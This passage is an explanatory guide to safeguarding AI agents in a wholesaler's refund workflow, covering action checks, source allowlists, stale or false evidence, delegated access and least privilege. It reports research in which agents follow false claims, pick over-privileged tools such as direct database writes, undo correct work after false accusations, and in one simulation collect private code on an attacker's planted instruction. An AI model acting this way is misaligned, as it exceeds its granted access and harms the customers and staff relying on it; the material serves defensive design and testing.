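Some changes are wrong even on the right record, such as cancelling an order that has already left the warehouse. If the tool accepts any valid order number, the model's reading of the policy is the only safeguard. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put four rules into ordinary code that reads the database before each change. They used the airline tasks in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, where the booking tools don't enforce the airline's policy. Without the checks, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left wrong data without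 producing an error message.

The checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single set of runs. The checks helped in these tasks because a forbidden change would have made the task fail anyway, and blocking it gave the agent another chance. In one task, a customer gave false details to get a cancellation that policy forbade. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

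The rules varied enormously in quality, as a comparison with the correct solutions showed:

| Rule | Times it blocked a change | Blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% |
| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 5% |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation rule, while the baggage rule mostly blocked correct work. Some agents also kept retrying a blocked action until they failed the task. A company should therefore test each new rule against past changes known to be correct. A model can help write the rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the same airline policy into 16 rules, which blocked none of the 49 changes in the correct solutions.

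Reddy and colleagues found no benefit in a set of retail tasks where the tools already enforced their own rules. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, though a faulty rule blocked some valid retries. If the wholesaler controls the cancellation tool, it should put the rule there, so that the rule also applies to staff and other software.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove that their checking program applies its rules exactly as written. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested five small models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks. The models made at least 33 forbidden changes without the checks and none with them. The design guarantees that no forbidden change gets through as long as every action passes through the program and the data it reads is correct.

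Many of the blocked calls involved the wrong record or a missing confirmation. In 268 cases the agent tried to act on something that didn't belong to the customer, and in 338 it tried to make a change the customer had not confirmed. Blocking calls lowered the success rate, but by less when the agent was told why. Success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the program only said that it had not carried out the action, and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The proof doesn't cover rules that nobody wrote, and a model acting as judge still found breaches of the full policy in 6.5% of conversations with hints, down from 9.7% without any checks.

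A company also has to decide what happens when a check itself fails, for instance because the database is down. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead so that a faulty check never stops valid work, while LeanGuard blocks it. Blocking is safer for a refund or a deletion.

Checks for repeated actions recognise a second identical payment, but they won't catch the first change to the wrong record, because it looks new. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) studied agents that resumed work after a failure and found that comparing each call with earlier ones would have flagged only 4 or 5 of 15 wrong changes.

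Even a correct check can go out of date before the agent makes the change. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action and to the version of the records it depends on, and accepts it only once. If the Ferry Lane delivery leaves the warehouse after the café confirms the cancellation, the agent has to check the order again and get a new confirmation.

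## Deciding which sources the agent may rely on

An agent can find the right customer and still apply the wrong rule. Suppose the clerk's request to refund Northgate Catering arrives on Wednesday 2 December 2026. The agent has confirmed the account and the amount, £540 for three broken cases including tax, and needs to know whether a manager must approve it. It searches the document store for "refund limit damaged delivery" and gets four results, in this order:

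1. A storm-damage waiver, which let clerks refund up to £2,000 for damaged deliveries without approval. It covered refunds issued in November.
2. A draft of next year's refund policy, which requires approval above £1,000.
3. A log entry for an £800 refund that a clerk issued in November without approval.
4. The current refund policy, which requires approval above £500.

The clerk, who has seen the draft, adds that "the limit is £1,000 now". Only the current policy applies, so the refund needs a manager's approval. If the agent relies on the clerk or any other document, it pays the refund without asking for that approval.

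### Why search returns the wrong document

Search tools for agents usually rank documents by how closely their meaning matches the question, regardless of who approved them or when they apply. If an agent searches for the refund rules on a damaged delivery, a waiver about damaged deliveries can rank above the current policy, which covers every kind of refund, even if the waiver has expired.

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the deadline almost equally well. Sometimes the document that settles a question hardly resembles it. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a security notice describes a software flaw with no fix, and a later release note announces one. The release note ranked 420th of 2,300 documents for a question about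 the flaw, so the system answered that no fix existed.

Showing the model each document's date helps only a little. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studied cases in which an outdated document turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Models responded modestly when the date was changed, but strongly when the text stated explicitly when the evidence stopped applying. "Expired on 30 November" is therefore a better label for the waiver than "issued on 1 November".

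Preferring the newest document doesn't work either, since at the wholesaler that is the unapproved draft. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) includes a question about a city's 2023 guideline, which expired in May 2025. A separate 2024 document applied after that, so a system that always chose the newer document would have switched too early.

An agent's own saved notes can also go out of date. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tested small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on stale notes. When only the stale note was available, the models used the old value in 92–100% of cases. When the current value was stored beside it, the two smallest models used the old one half the time, while the two larger ones almost never did. Stale notes that looked recent did the most harm to the larger models.

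### How often agents accept false claims

Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, built 55 test cases from 11 kinds of technical and office task. In each case, the agent could find the right answer in current records, but it also came across a plausible false claim in a source such as a document, a tool result or a saved note. In one task, the agent had to choose the ledger for reconciling bills. The company's register and policy named the current ledger, but a guidance note incorrectly listed an archived one as still in use for reconciliation. The agent failed if its final file named the archived ledger.

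Agents followed the false claim in 83.3% of 3,850 runs, which covered 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, failed in 55.3% of its runs, and the worst, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, failed in 96.4%. On the ledger task, every combination failed in at least 80% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in every run.

These rates overstate the risk in ordinary work, because every case contained a false claim and the researchers used the results of each round of tests to design the next. The models also date from May 2026 or earlier, so a finding about the software around them may stay relevant for longer. Sheng and colleagues read the code of four open-source programs for running agents. All four could require permission before the agent ran a command, but none made the agent check a claim against a current, authoritative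 source. A person who sees only the command may not realise that it rests on a false claim.

False claims can also come from users. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 197 multi-step tasks and added one false sentence about which operation would do the job. The models carried out the wrong operation in 36.3% of cases when the user sounded confident and 27.7% when the user sounded unsure. The rate was 27.8% when the false claim was instead a policy note in a tool's output, of the kind an unmaintained tool might still return.

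A company would miss some of these errors if it checked only the final result. Models carried out the unnecessary operation in 14.5% of the tasks they completed successfully both with and without the false policy note. These were open models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make this kind of error less often. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested, for instance, never acted on a user's false claim about a record.

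Users can also talk an agent into undoing correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that when a user falsely accused coding agents of a mistake, the agents damaged work they had done correctly, sometimes even after recognising the evidence that it was right. At the wholesaler, a clerk's mistaken complaint about a past refund could lead the agent to issue a second refund.

Agents sometimes ignore good evidence even after reading it. In 68 (72%) of the failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's records already contained evidence contradicting its mistake. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs, and in 19 others they acknowledged it but carried on. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted documentation for a command that would return the complete solution to a task. Agents saw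 it in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

It is therefore safer for the wholesaler to remove documents that don't apply, such as the draft policy, before the model reads them. If the agent is given both the draft and the current policy, the wholesaler can't rely on it to identify which one applies.

### Why the model can't rank the sources by itself

Developers can train a model to weigh conflicting documents. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five situations: the documents agree, complement one another, express different opinions, include outdated information or include misinformation. The model should give a balanced summary of differing opinions, but if one document contains an outdated refund limit, it should give only the current limit.

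The researchers trained four open models to judge each document in writing, name the kind of conflict, and then answer or refuse. They tested the models on 736 questions, including 128 that could not be answered from the supplied documents. The training raised every model's F1 score, which here penalises both needless and missed refusals, from at most 0.429 to at least 0.826. Three untrained models that were prompted to take notes on each document refused none of the 128 unanswerable questions.

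The training taught the models when to answer, but the share of responses that reached the right conclusion rose in only 7 of 12 comparisons. The models also had to judge from the documents supplied, and an agent may not be able to tell from the wording of the wholesaler's draft that the financial controller never approved it.

A company can instead tell the model which sources it may rely on. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, using five open models and 450 tasks. Each prompt contained enough valid evidence to determine the right action, plus a competing claim marked as untrusted. Adding a written policy on which sources had authority reduced the error rate from 14.9% to 9.5%. One model's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, but another's did not improve. A written policy is worth including, but code has to enforce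 the most important rules.

### An allowlist for refund rules

An allowlist of sources names the documents and records that an agent may rely on for each kind of question. The wholesaler could build one as follows:

1. List the questions whose answers permit or limit an action, such as "Who must approve this refund?"
2. Choose the sources that can answer each question, and name an owner who can approve or withdraw them.
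3. Record each source's status, such as draft, approved or withdrawn. Approve a particular version, so that a later edit needs its own approval.
4. Record the dates on which it applies, and whether they refer to the order, the delivery or the refund.
5. Record the topics it covers.
6. Rank the sources that could conflict. A temporary exception normally has to outrank the general policy, or it would have no effect.
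7. Decide what happens if no approved source answers the question. The agent should ask the owner or decline, and never fall back on the next search result.

The entries for the Northgate refund might look like this:

| Source | Owner | Status | Applies to | What it can settle | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-damage waiver | Financial controller | Approved | Refunds issued 1–30 November 2026 | Approval limit for damaged deliveries | 1 |
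| Refund policy, version 3 | Financial controller | Approved | Refunds issued since 1 March 2026 | Approval limit for all refunds | 2 |
| Refund policy, version 4 | Financial controller | Draft | Refunds issued from 1 January 2027 | Approval limit for all refunds | 2 |
| Refund log | Service manager | Approved | All past refunds | What the company has already paid | – |

Before the model sees any search results, code removes the sources that don't qualify. It removes the refund log because it can't settle an approval limit, version 4 because it is a draft, and the waiver because it expired two days ago. That leaves version 3, so the agent asks a manager to approve the £540 and names the policy and version in its request. The clerk's statement can't change the limit, but the agent can tell the clerk which policy applies and who owns it.

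If the clerk had issued the refund on 30 November, both the waiver and version 3 would have applied, and the clerk could have refunded £540 without a manager because the waiver ranks higher. If the waiver had covered November deliveries instead of November refunds, it would still have applied on 2 December, because Northgate's delivery arrived on Friday 27 November. And if the controller had withdrawn version 3 early, the agent would have had no source it could rely on and would have had to ask the controller, even though the draft contains a limit.

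The system in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* similarly filters documents by issuer, jurisdiction, effective date and whether a later document has replaced them. It answers only if the remaining evidence is sufficient. The paper argues that similarity scores cannot distinguish the document in force from one that reads like it. Some evidence suggests that tracking versions improves accuracy. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, a system that records how versions of a document relate. VersionRAG answered 90% of questions about document versions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary search.

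### Testing the list

A test should check which source the agent used as well as what it did. The wholesaler could take past refunds with known answers and try four changes:

- **Add a document that doesn't apply,** such as a draft with a higher limit. The answer should stay the same.
- **Change only the date.** The same documents should permit a £540 refund without approval on 30 November and require approval on 2 December.
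- **Remove the approved source.** The agent should ask or decline. In one of Liao and colleagues' tasks, a user authorised two bags while an old preference listed four. The model correctly chose two, but switched to four when the researchers removed the user's authorisation.
- **Compare a misleading source with no source.** *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) uses this comparison to find out whether bad evidence makes an agent perform worse than it would with none.

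An agent can choose the right action for the wrong reason. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested this with MATRIX, a program that records which policies and facts each decision depends on. Salas wrote five scenarios and 13 company records, including drafts and expired waivers, and ran each scenario three times with Phi-4, a small open model. In the direct set-up, the model searched the records, chose an action and cited its sources. With MATRIX, the model first judged which records applied, and the program tied the decision to those records.

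Both set-ups chose the right action in all 15 runs. In six runs, the direct set-up cited a record with no authority over the decision, despite instructions to reject drafts, expired waivers and similar records. MATRIX never did this, but it used 36 model calls instead of 30. The six errors came from only two scenarios, neither of which had a governing record to cite. The extra judgement in MATRIX can also be wrong. A version that made it in every scenario relied on an irrelevant exception in two runs.

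The right citation matters when a policy changes, because the company has to find the decisions that depended on it. In another of Salas's tests, a privacy policy changed after an agent had completed six tasks. MATRIX identified the one task that depended on the policy and repeated only that task. The set-up without citation records had to repeat all six to be safe.

Salas also tested a completeness rule, which sends a case to a person if a required kind of source is missing. In 12 runs with a source missing, the rule did this every time, while Phi-4 never suggested it. The rule also did not trigger in any of 120 runs where nothing was missing. But Salas wrote both the rule and the cases.

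The rule then failed its first test on cases prepared separately. AI agents in separate roles assembled 30 sets of documents and judged which were complete. The rule blocked all 30, which was right for the 23 incomplete sets and wrong for the seven complete ones, so its accuracy was 77%. After a repair, it still let through only 3 of 20 complete sets.

The code had applied the rule correctly, but the rule's definition of completeness did not fit the new cases. The wholesaler would make the same kind of mistake if it required a regional policy for every refund when most regions have none. Someone other than the rule's author should therefore write some of the test cases, and the company should measure wrongly blocked cases separately from missed ones.

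### When an approved source is wrong or the list is too strict

Approved sources and definitions can be wrong or go out of date without anyone noticing, so each one needs a review date, after which the agent checks with its owner.

People outside the company can also change what the agent reads. A supplier can edit its own web page, and customers can often write in the notes on their accounts. If the wholesaler approves a web address or a database field as a source, it also approves whatever someone puts there later. The wholesaler can store the approved version of each rule where only the rule's owner can change it. It can't lock a field that customers need to edit, so the agent should rely on that field only for matters the customer may decide, such as a preferred delivery time.

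Checking quotations doesn't solve these problems, because an exact quotation from the wholesaler's draft policy would pass the check. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the financial data company Bloomberg that copies passages from documents before it answers. Code compares each passage with the cited document in runs of five words, and keeps it whole only if more than 70% of those runs match. This eliminated links to documents that the search had not returned, which had appeared in 18% of the larger test model's answers under ordinary prompting.

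A strict list can also exclude useful evidence. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) warns that an answer based only on permitted documents can look complete when important evidence is missing. Suppose the controller emails staff to suspend all refunds to Northgate during a fraud investigation, but nobody adds the email to the list. An agent that reads only listed sources will keep issuing them.

One compromise is to let unlisted material make the agent more cautious, but never less. The agent would then ask the controller about the email about fraud, but would not issue a larger refund because a message announced a higher limit. False or outdated messages would also lead it to ask unnecessary questions, which the wholesaler could reduce by accepting such warnings only from staff.

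### Facts and instructions

An agent can accept facts from a source without following its instructions. Northgate's email is evidence that its delivery arrived broken. If Northgate also asks in that email for the refund to go to a new bank account, the agent should verify the request, because the email can't authorize a change of account. The allowlist can state whether each source may supply facts, set rules or trigger actions, and most sources should only supply facts.

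In one of Sheng and colleagues' cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether a database change could go ahead. A downloaded program contained a claim that the change should proceed, and running it would have recorded that decision. The agent read the program as evidence, worked out what it would do, and checked the claim against the approval records instead of treating it as permission. In all five attempts, it recorded the correct decision without running the program.

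Attackers can exploit agents that don't make this distinction by hiding instructions in documents, so companies need separate limits on where data can go. But refusing to follow such instructions doesn't protect an agent from false facts. Waqas and colleagues note that the models they tested were still trying to help the user when they accepted a false claim. An agent that ignores every instruction in the draft policy can still accept the policy's £1,000 limit as true.

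## Giving the agent an identity and narrow permissions

The wholesaler's agent signs in to the finance system through a service account that can access the records of all 200,000 customers, although a refund concerns only one. To narrow this access, the company has to decide whose identity the agent uses, which tools it gets, which rows and fields those tools can reach, whether it may change anything, how long the access lasts and who can end it. The goal is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its current task needs.

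Few companies keep permissions narrow even for people and ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

### A separate identity

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it sign in as the employee who uses it. If that employee is a finance clerk, a refund appears in the log under her name whether she or the agent issued it. The company can't block the agent without blocking her too. The agent can also do everything she can, which is how Amazon's Kiro came to have an engineer's overly broad permissions.

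If the agent has its own identity, the company can give it an owner, limit its permissions, log its actions separately and switch it off. Each job should have a separate identity. The agent that reports revenue doesn't need the refund tool, so it shouldn't share an identity with an agent that does.

Standards for agent identity and permissions are still in progress. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper about a possible demonstration of existing identity standards on AI agents. NIST asked how companies should identify agents, authorise them and audit what they do. It received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), has since released a summary of them, and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. NIST also began a series of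 articles with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation. The series continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on a related topic, protecting access tokens. For now, a company has to build on the sign-in standards it already uses.

### Service account or delegated access

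Delegated access is usually better when a person asks the agent for something, because the agent then works within that person's rights. A service account suits work that runs without a request, such as a nightly revenue report. The account for that report should have permission only to read the ledger.

The wholesaler must then also limit who receives the report. If the report lists individual customers and goes to the whole sales team, a northern representative sees southern customers after all.

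### Delegation step by step

Most delegated access relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited use of an account without handing over a password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the version dated 28 July, adapts OAuth to agents. At the wholesaler, the agent's software would connect to a tool server in front of the finance system, and a separate authorisation server would issue the tokens:

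1. The agent's software calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply gives the location of the authorisation server and should list the scopes the request needs, such as reading orders.
2. The software identifies itself to the authorisation server. It may not reuse credentials that a different authorisation server issued, a rule the Model Context Protocol clarified in the July version.
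3. The software opens a browser page where the clerk signs in and approves the request. The request names both the scopes and the one tool server that will accept the token.
4. The authorisation server returns a code. The software checks where the code came from, then exchanges it for an access token.
5. The software attaches the token to every call. The tool server checks that the token is valid, was issued for that server and covers the action.
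6. If a later action needs more, such as creating a refund, the server refuses again and lists the missing scopes. The software can then request a new token, a process called step-up authorisation.

The protocol makes authorisation optional, and these rules cover only tools reached over the web. Tools that run on the same computer as the agent instead take their credentials from the computer's environment, where the coding assistant in Udinmwen's report found live passwords.

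Permissions also tend to accumulate. A step-up request should include the scopes the software asked for earlier, so that it doesn't lose them. A long session can therefore end with far more access than its last task needs. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request requires, the software asks for every scope the server advertises. The server's operator is responsible for keeping that list minimal.

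A scope is also usually too coarse for customer data. A "read orders" scope doesn't specify whose orders, so the database or the tool server has to limit which rows the agent can read.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, either because it was tricked or because it made a mistake. The wholesaler's agent becomes one if it uses the service account to fetch a southern customer's invoices for a northern representative. This requires no break-in, because the finance system receives a valid request from an account with the right permissions.

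Delegated tokens reduce the problem but can recreate it. If a calendar server received the clerk's token and the finance server also accepted it, whoever ran the calendar server could issue refunds in her name. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires each server to check that a token was issued for it, and forbids servers from passing tokens on.

Under the ban, the wholesaler's tool server can't forward the clerk's token to the database behind it, so it needs its own credential. If that credential is the old service account, the server must restrict every query to the clerk's customers, as GROUND's checks do for generated SQL. Otherwise the confused deputy problem remains, because the server can return other customers' records to the clerk.

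### The overlap of three sets of rights

An action should go ahead only if the user, the agent and the task each permit it:

allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here U, A and T are the rights of the user, the agent and the task. Each is a set of pairs, and each pair joins an action to a record. For the Northgate refund they might be:

| Whose rights | Customers | Orders | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's service account | 200,000 | All | Read orders, create refunds |
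| The employee | 30,000 | All of theirs | Read orders, create refunds, change bank details |
| The refund task | 1 | 12 | Read orders, create one refund |
| **Overlap** | **1** | **12** | **Read orders, create one refund** |

Delegated access alone cuts the agent's reach from 200,000 customers to 30,000, and the task limit cuts it to the one customer the refund concerns. If Northgate were outside the employee's area, no customer would fall within both limits and the agent would have to refuse. The employee can change bank details but the agent can't, so an emailed request to pay a new account would also fail.

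Permissions need to be compared as pairs, each made up of an action and a customer. Suppose the employee may read 30,000 customers' orders but issue refunds to only 5,000 of them. A program that compared actions and customers separately would find "create refunds" on the list of actions and all 30,000 customers on the list of customers, and would let the agent issue refunds to the 25,000 customers whose orders she may only read.

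The task's permissions also can't be set until the agent has identified the customer, so the work needs two stages. First, the agent gets a search tool that covers the employee's 30,000 customers but returns only the details needed to tell them apart. After the agent or the clerk confirms the record, ordinary code grants access to that customer's record and 12 orders. The model shouldn't set this limit itself, because it could widen it by mistake.

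### Which tools the agent gets

An agent with several tools for the same job may choose one that is more powerful than the job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases, citing *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026).

Yang and colleagues wrote 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the staff records. All six tools can do this. Three go through the normal personnel process, while the other three use far more authority, for example by writing directly to the database and skipping its checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works. The agent counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

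The 30% therefore mostly measures how agents react to errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at once in 5 tasks, after one ordinary tool in 13 and after two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on some of the same models and also recorded the first call separately:

| Model | Over-privileged, original test | Over-privileged, repeat | Powerful tool on first call, repeat |
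|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The repeat covered four of the six models that had exceeded 30%, and two of those four fell well below it. Differences in tool order and in how each team ran the models may explain part of this. The headline number is therefore unreliable, and none of these models is current. The effect of errors is better supported. When no tool failed, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks and a larger Qwen3 model did so in 6.1%. When the ordinary tools failed first, 56.6% and 63.4% were counted as over-privileged.

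*FORTIS* (2026), another test of excess privilege, found causes other than errors. Models preferred tools with fewer inputs to fill in, chose a broad tool when a request had several targets, and chose a stronger tool when a weaker one lacked an optional feature.

General safety training doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both refused far more often, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed at privilege worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

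A simpler method is to label each tool with its level of privilege and tell the model to prefer the lowest. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B's over-privileged rate in the repeat fell from 38.4% to 2.9%. This drop overstates the benefit because the score excludes cases where the model used a powerful tool after all three ordinary ones had failed once. With those cases included, the model used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks, down from 77.2%. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools rather than preventing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it often stopped after the errors and, without the added instruction, completed only 19.9% of tasks.

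The wholesaler's safest course is to leave out the tool that writes directly to the database, since the agent can issue refunds through the refund tool. The harness can also retry after a temporary error, so that most of the failures that lead the model to escalate never reach it. Each retry of a refund must carry the same reference number, and the finance system must recognise it. Otherwise, a refund that went through just before the error would be paid twice.

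### Rows, fields and actions

Once the agent has the right tools, the company has to limit what each tool can reach. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework that checks these limits at every call. A permission pairs an action, such as reading, with a place in a hierarchy, such as all of one customer's orders. When the agent calls a tool, code supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the permissions granted to the agent cover all of them.

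Suppose the wholesaler's agent may read only the orders of Northgate in Leeds, but it requests the orders of both Northgates, in Leeds and York. AC4A subtracts what the agent may read from what it requested. The York orders are left over, so the call fails. AC4A repeats this check for each type of action, so permission to read orders never lets the agent change them.

Permission to create records can also be separate from permission to change them. An agent that may create refunds but not edit them can't alter last month's payments. Access can be limited by field as well. An agent handling refunds needs the order lines and the amounts, but not the customer's bank details if the finance system always pays back to the original account.

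Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the AC4A framework on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight-booking task. In the game, an agent without permissions couldn't list past games. With read access, it could list them but not delete any. AC4A also works on web pages, where it hides protected parts before the agent sees them. The demonstrations show that the checks can work on both kinds of interface, but they don't measure how many errors the checks prevent or how much useful work they block.

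AC4A also depends on the application describing its calls correctly. If a calendar's code declares that a call reads January when it reads to mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. On web pages, the agent can see anything that nobody has mapped. A company should therefore test the mapping by requesting records just outside the limit as well as records inside it.

### Five ways to decide access

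A company can base its access rules on different facts about a request. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) defines role-based, attribute-based and purpose-based control. Task-scoped control grants access for a single job. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets rules that neither users nor agents can loosen.

| Model | What decides | In the Northgate refund | Main weakness |
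|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The person's job | Service clerks may issue refunds | The same access for every task |
| Attribute-based | Facts about the person and the record | Northern clerks may refund northern customers | Wrong or outdated facts |
| Purpose-based | Why the data is needed | Delivery records may serve refunds, but not marketing | The stated purpose may be false |
| Task-scoped | The current job | One customer, 12 orders, one refund | The task may turn out to need more |
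| Mandatory | A central rule | No agent may change bank details | No room for a justified exception |

These controls work best in combination. Roles and attributes limit the agent to the employee's 30,000 customers, the task narrows that to one customer, and a mandatory rule blocks access to bank details no matter who asks. Limiting use by purpose matters most when the same record has several uses. Without that limit, an agent with access to phone numbers for arranging deliveries could use them for a sales campaign.

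### How well software can scope a task

Limiting an agent's permissions to a task requires working out which ones the task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small language model could do this. Noyan used 600 invented office tasks for six departments, training the model on 500 and testing it on the other 100. Each task is labelled with the permissions it needs from a set of 15, which includes reading a database and sending external email. Each permission is weighted 1, 2 or 3 according to risk, and the 15 weights add up to 31.

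Limits by department removed 27.9% of that total on average. Adding the model's task-by-task predictions removed 84.4%. This is strong evidence that roles alone leave an agent with much more access than it needs.

The 84.4% counts every permission taken away, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. It therefore doesn't measure the share of danger removed. With both limits in place, 23% of tasks lacked at least one necessary permission. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system must keep this below 10% with a precision of at least 0.90, and no version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, left 11% of tasks without a necessary permission at its standard setting, but gave unneeded permissions to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

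The permissions in the test are also broad. "Read database" covers every customer, so even a perfect prediction would leave the wholesaler's agent with access to all 200,000. That one permission made up 34% of the weighted excess that remained. Splitting it into narrower permissions based on data sensitivity would probably help more than a better model, as Noyan concludes. The model's input also includes the task description, so an attacker who can alter the description can obtain extra permissions.

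Noyan added fixed bans on certain combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and calling outside websites. The bans changed nothing when added to the model's predictions. Without those predictions, they cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6–31% of their legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions and lost it because the department held both. Applying the ban only when an agent tries to use the second permission should avoid nearly all of these errors, but Noyan didn't test that.

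### How long access lasts and who can end it

An agent's permissions become excessive once the task that required them is over. Parkinson and colleagues' "elastic least privilege" would give an agent a small set of permanent permissions and grant any others only temporarily. In their example, temporary read access would expire after an hour, write access after 20 minutes and administrative access after less than seven.

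The agent would also pay for borrowed access from a budget that refills over time. The price per minute rises with the power of the access, with repeated requests, and as the session comes closer to a forbidden combination. The agent cannot buy that combination at any price. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all access above its baseline. The agent sees the prices and can return access early to conserve its budget, but the limits hold even if it ignores the prices.

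Parkinson and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of a coding agent. The agent used 93 units of its budget to fix a fault when it first borrowed read access, then write access for six minutes, and returned both. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. In a second case, an attacker's instruction made the agent collect private code. The agent held eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out, and the forbidden-combination rule stopped it from publishing them.

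No real agent took part, and the researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. The proposal left open whether agents respond to displayed prices. The later test of tool labels partly answers this, since on most models labels alone delayed the use of a powerful tool more than they prevented it.

What the proposal can guarantee is a limit on exposure. If e is the weighted access an agent holds above its baseline, b the budget at the start, r the refill per minute and Δ any extra credit the owner approves, then over t minutes

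∫ e dt ≤ b + rt + Δ.

With a budget of 600 and a refill of 5, an agent can hold at most 900 weighted minutes in an hour, or five write permissions for the whole hour. This limit holds only if every route to the data goes through the system that issues the permissions. It would not have held at PocketOS, where the agent found a token in an unrelated file. A time limit also doesn't restrict how much harm an agent can do within it. A refund takes seconds, so the wholesaler also needs to cap the number and amount of payments.

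Somebody must also be able to end access early. The agent's owner should have this power, along with whoever handles security incidents outside office hours. Three things can make a revocation fail:

- **Another permission covers the same data.** In AC4A, removing an agent's access to October's calendar has no effect if it also has access to the whole year.
- **The agent's software can get a new token.** OAuth has refresh tokens, which let software replace an expired access token without asking the user again. The owner has to cancel those too.
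- **The change takes time to spread.** Some servers store the result of an earlier check, and a request already under way may still finish.

A company can find out how long revocation takes by cancelling a test agent's access while it works and timing its last successful call.

### When needs aren't known in advance

The main objection to narrow permissions is that nobody can predict what an agent will need. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol, notes that agents may need more privileges as new information becomes available. Noyan's results support the objection. The small model had the full task description but still left about a fifth of tasks without something they needed.

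The objection is weaker for routine work. A refund nearly always needs the customer's orders, the delivery notes, the policy and one payment. The wholesaler can write that list once, try it on past refunds and correct it. In an investigation into why northern sales have fallen, however, where to look next depends on what the agent has already found. The company could then let the agent read broadly within the employee's rights, without letting it change any data.

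For tasks between these two, the agent can start with little access and ask for more. The owner sets an outer limit in advance, and code grants routine requests inside it. If Northgate's note mentions a replacement sent under another order, the agent can get read access to that order without a person's approval. A request for a second customer's account would go to a person. If the log shows that the agent requests the same extra access for most refunds, the owner can consider adding it to the standard list. Under the elastic proposal, frequent use starts a review but doesn't change the list automatically, because it doesn't prove that permanent access is safe.

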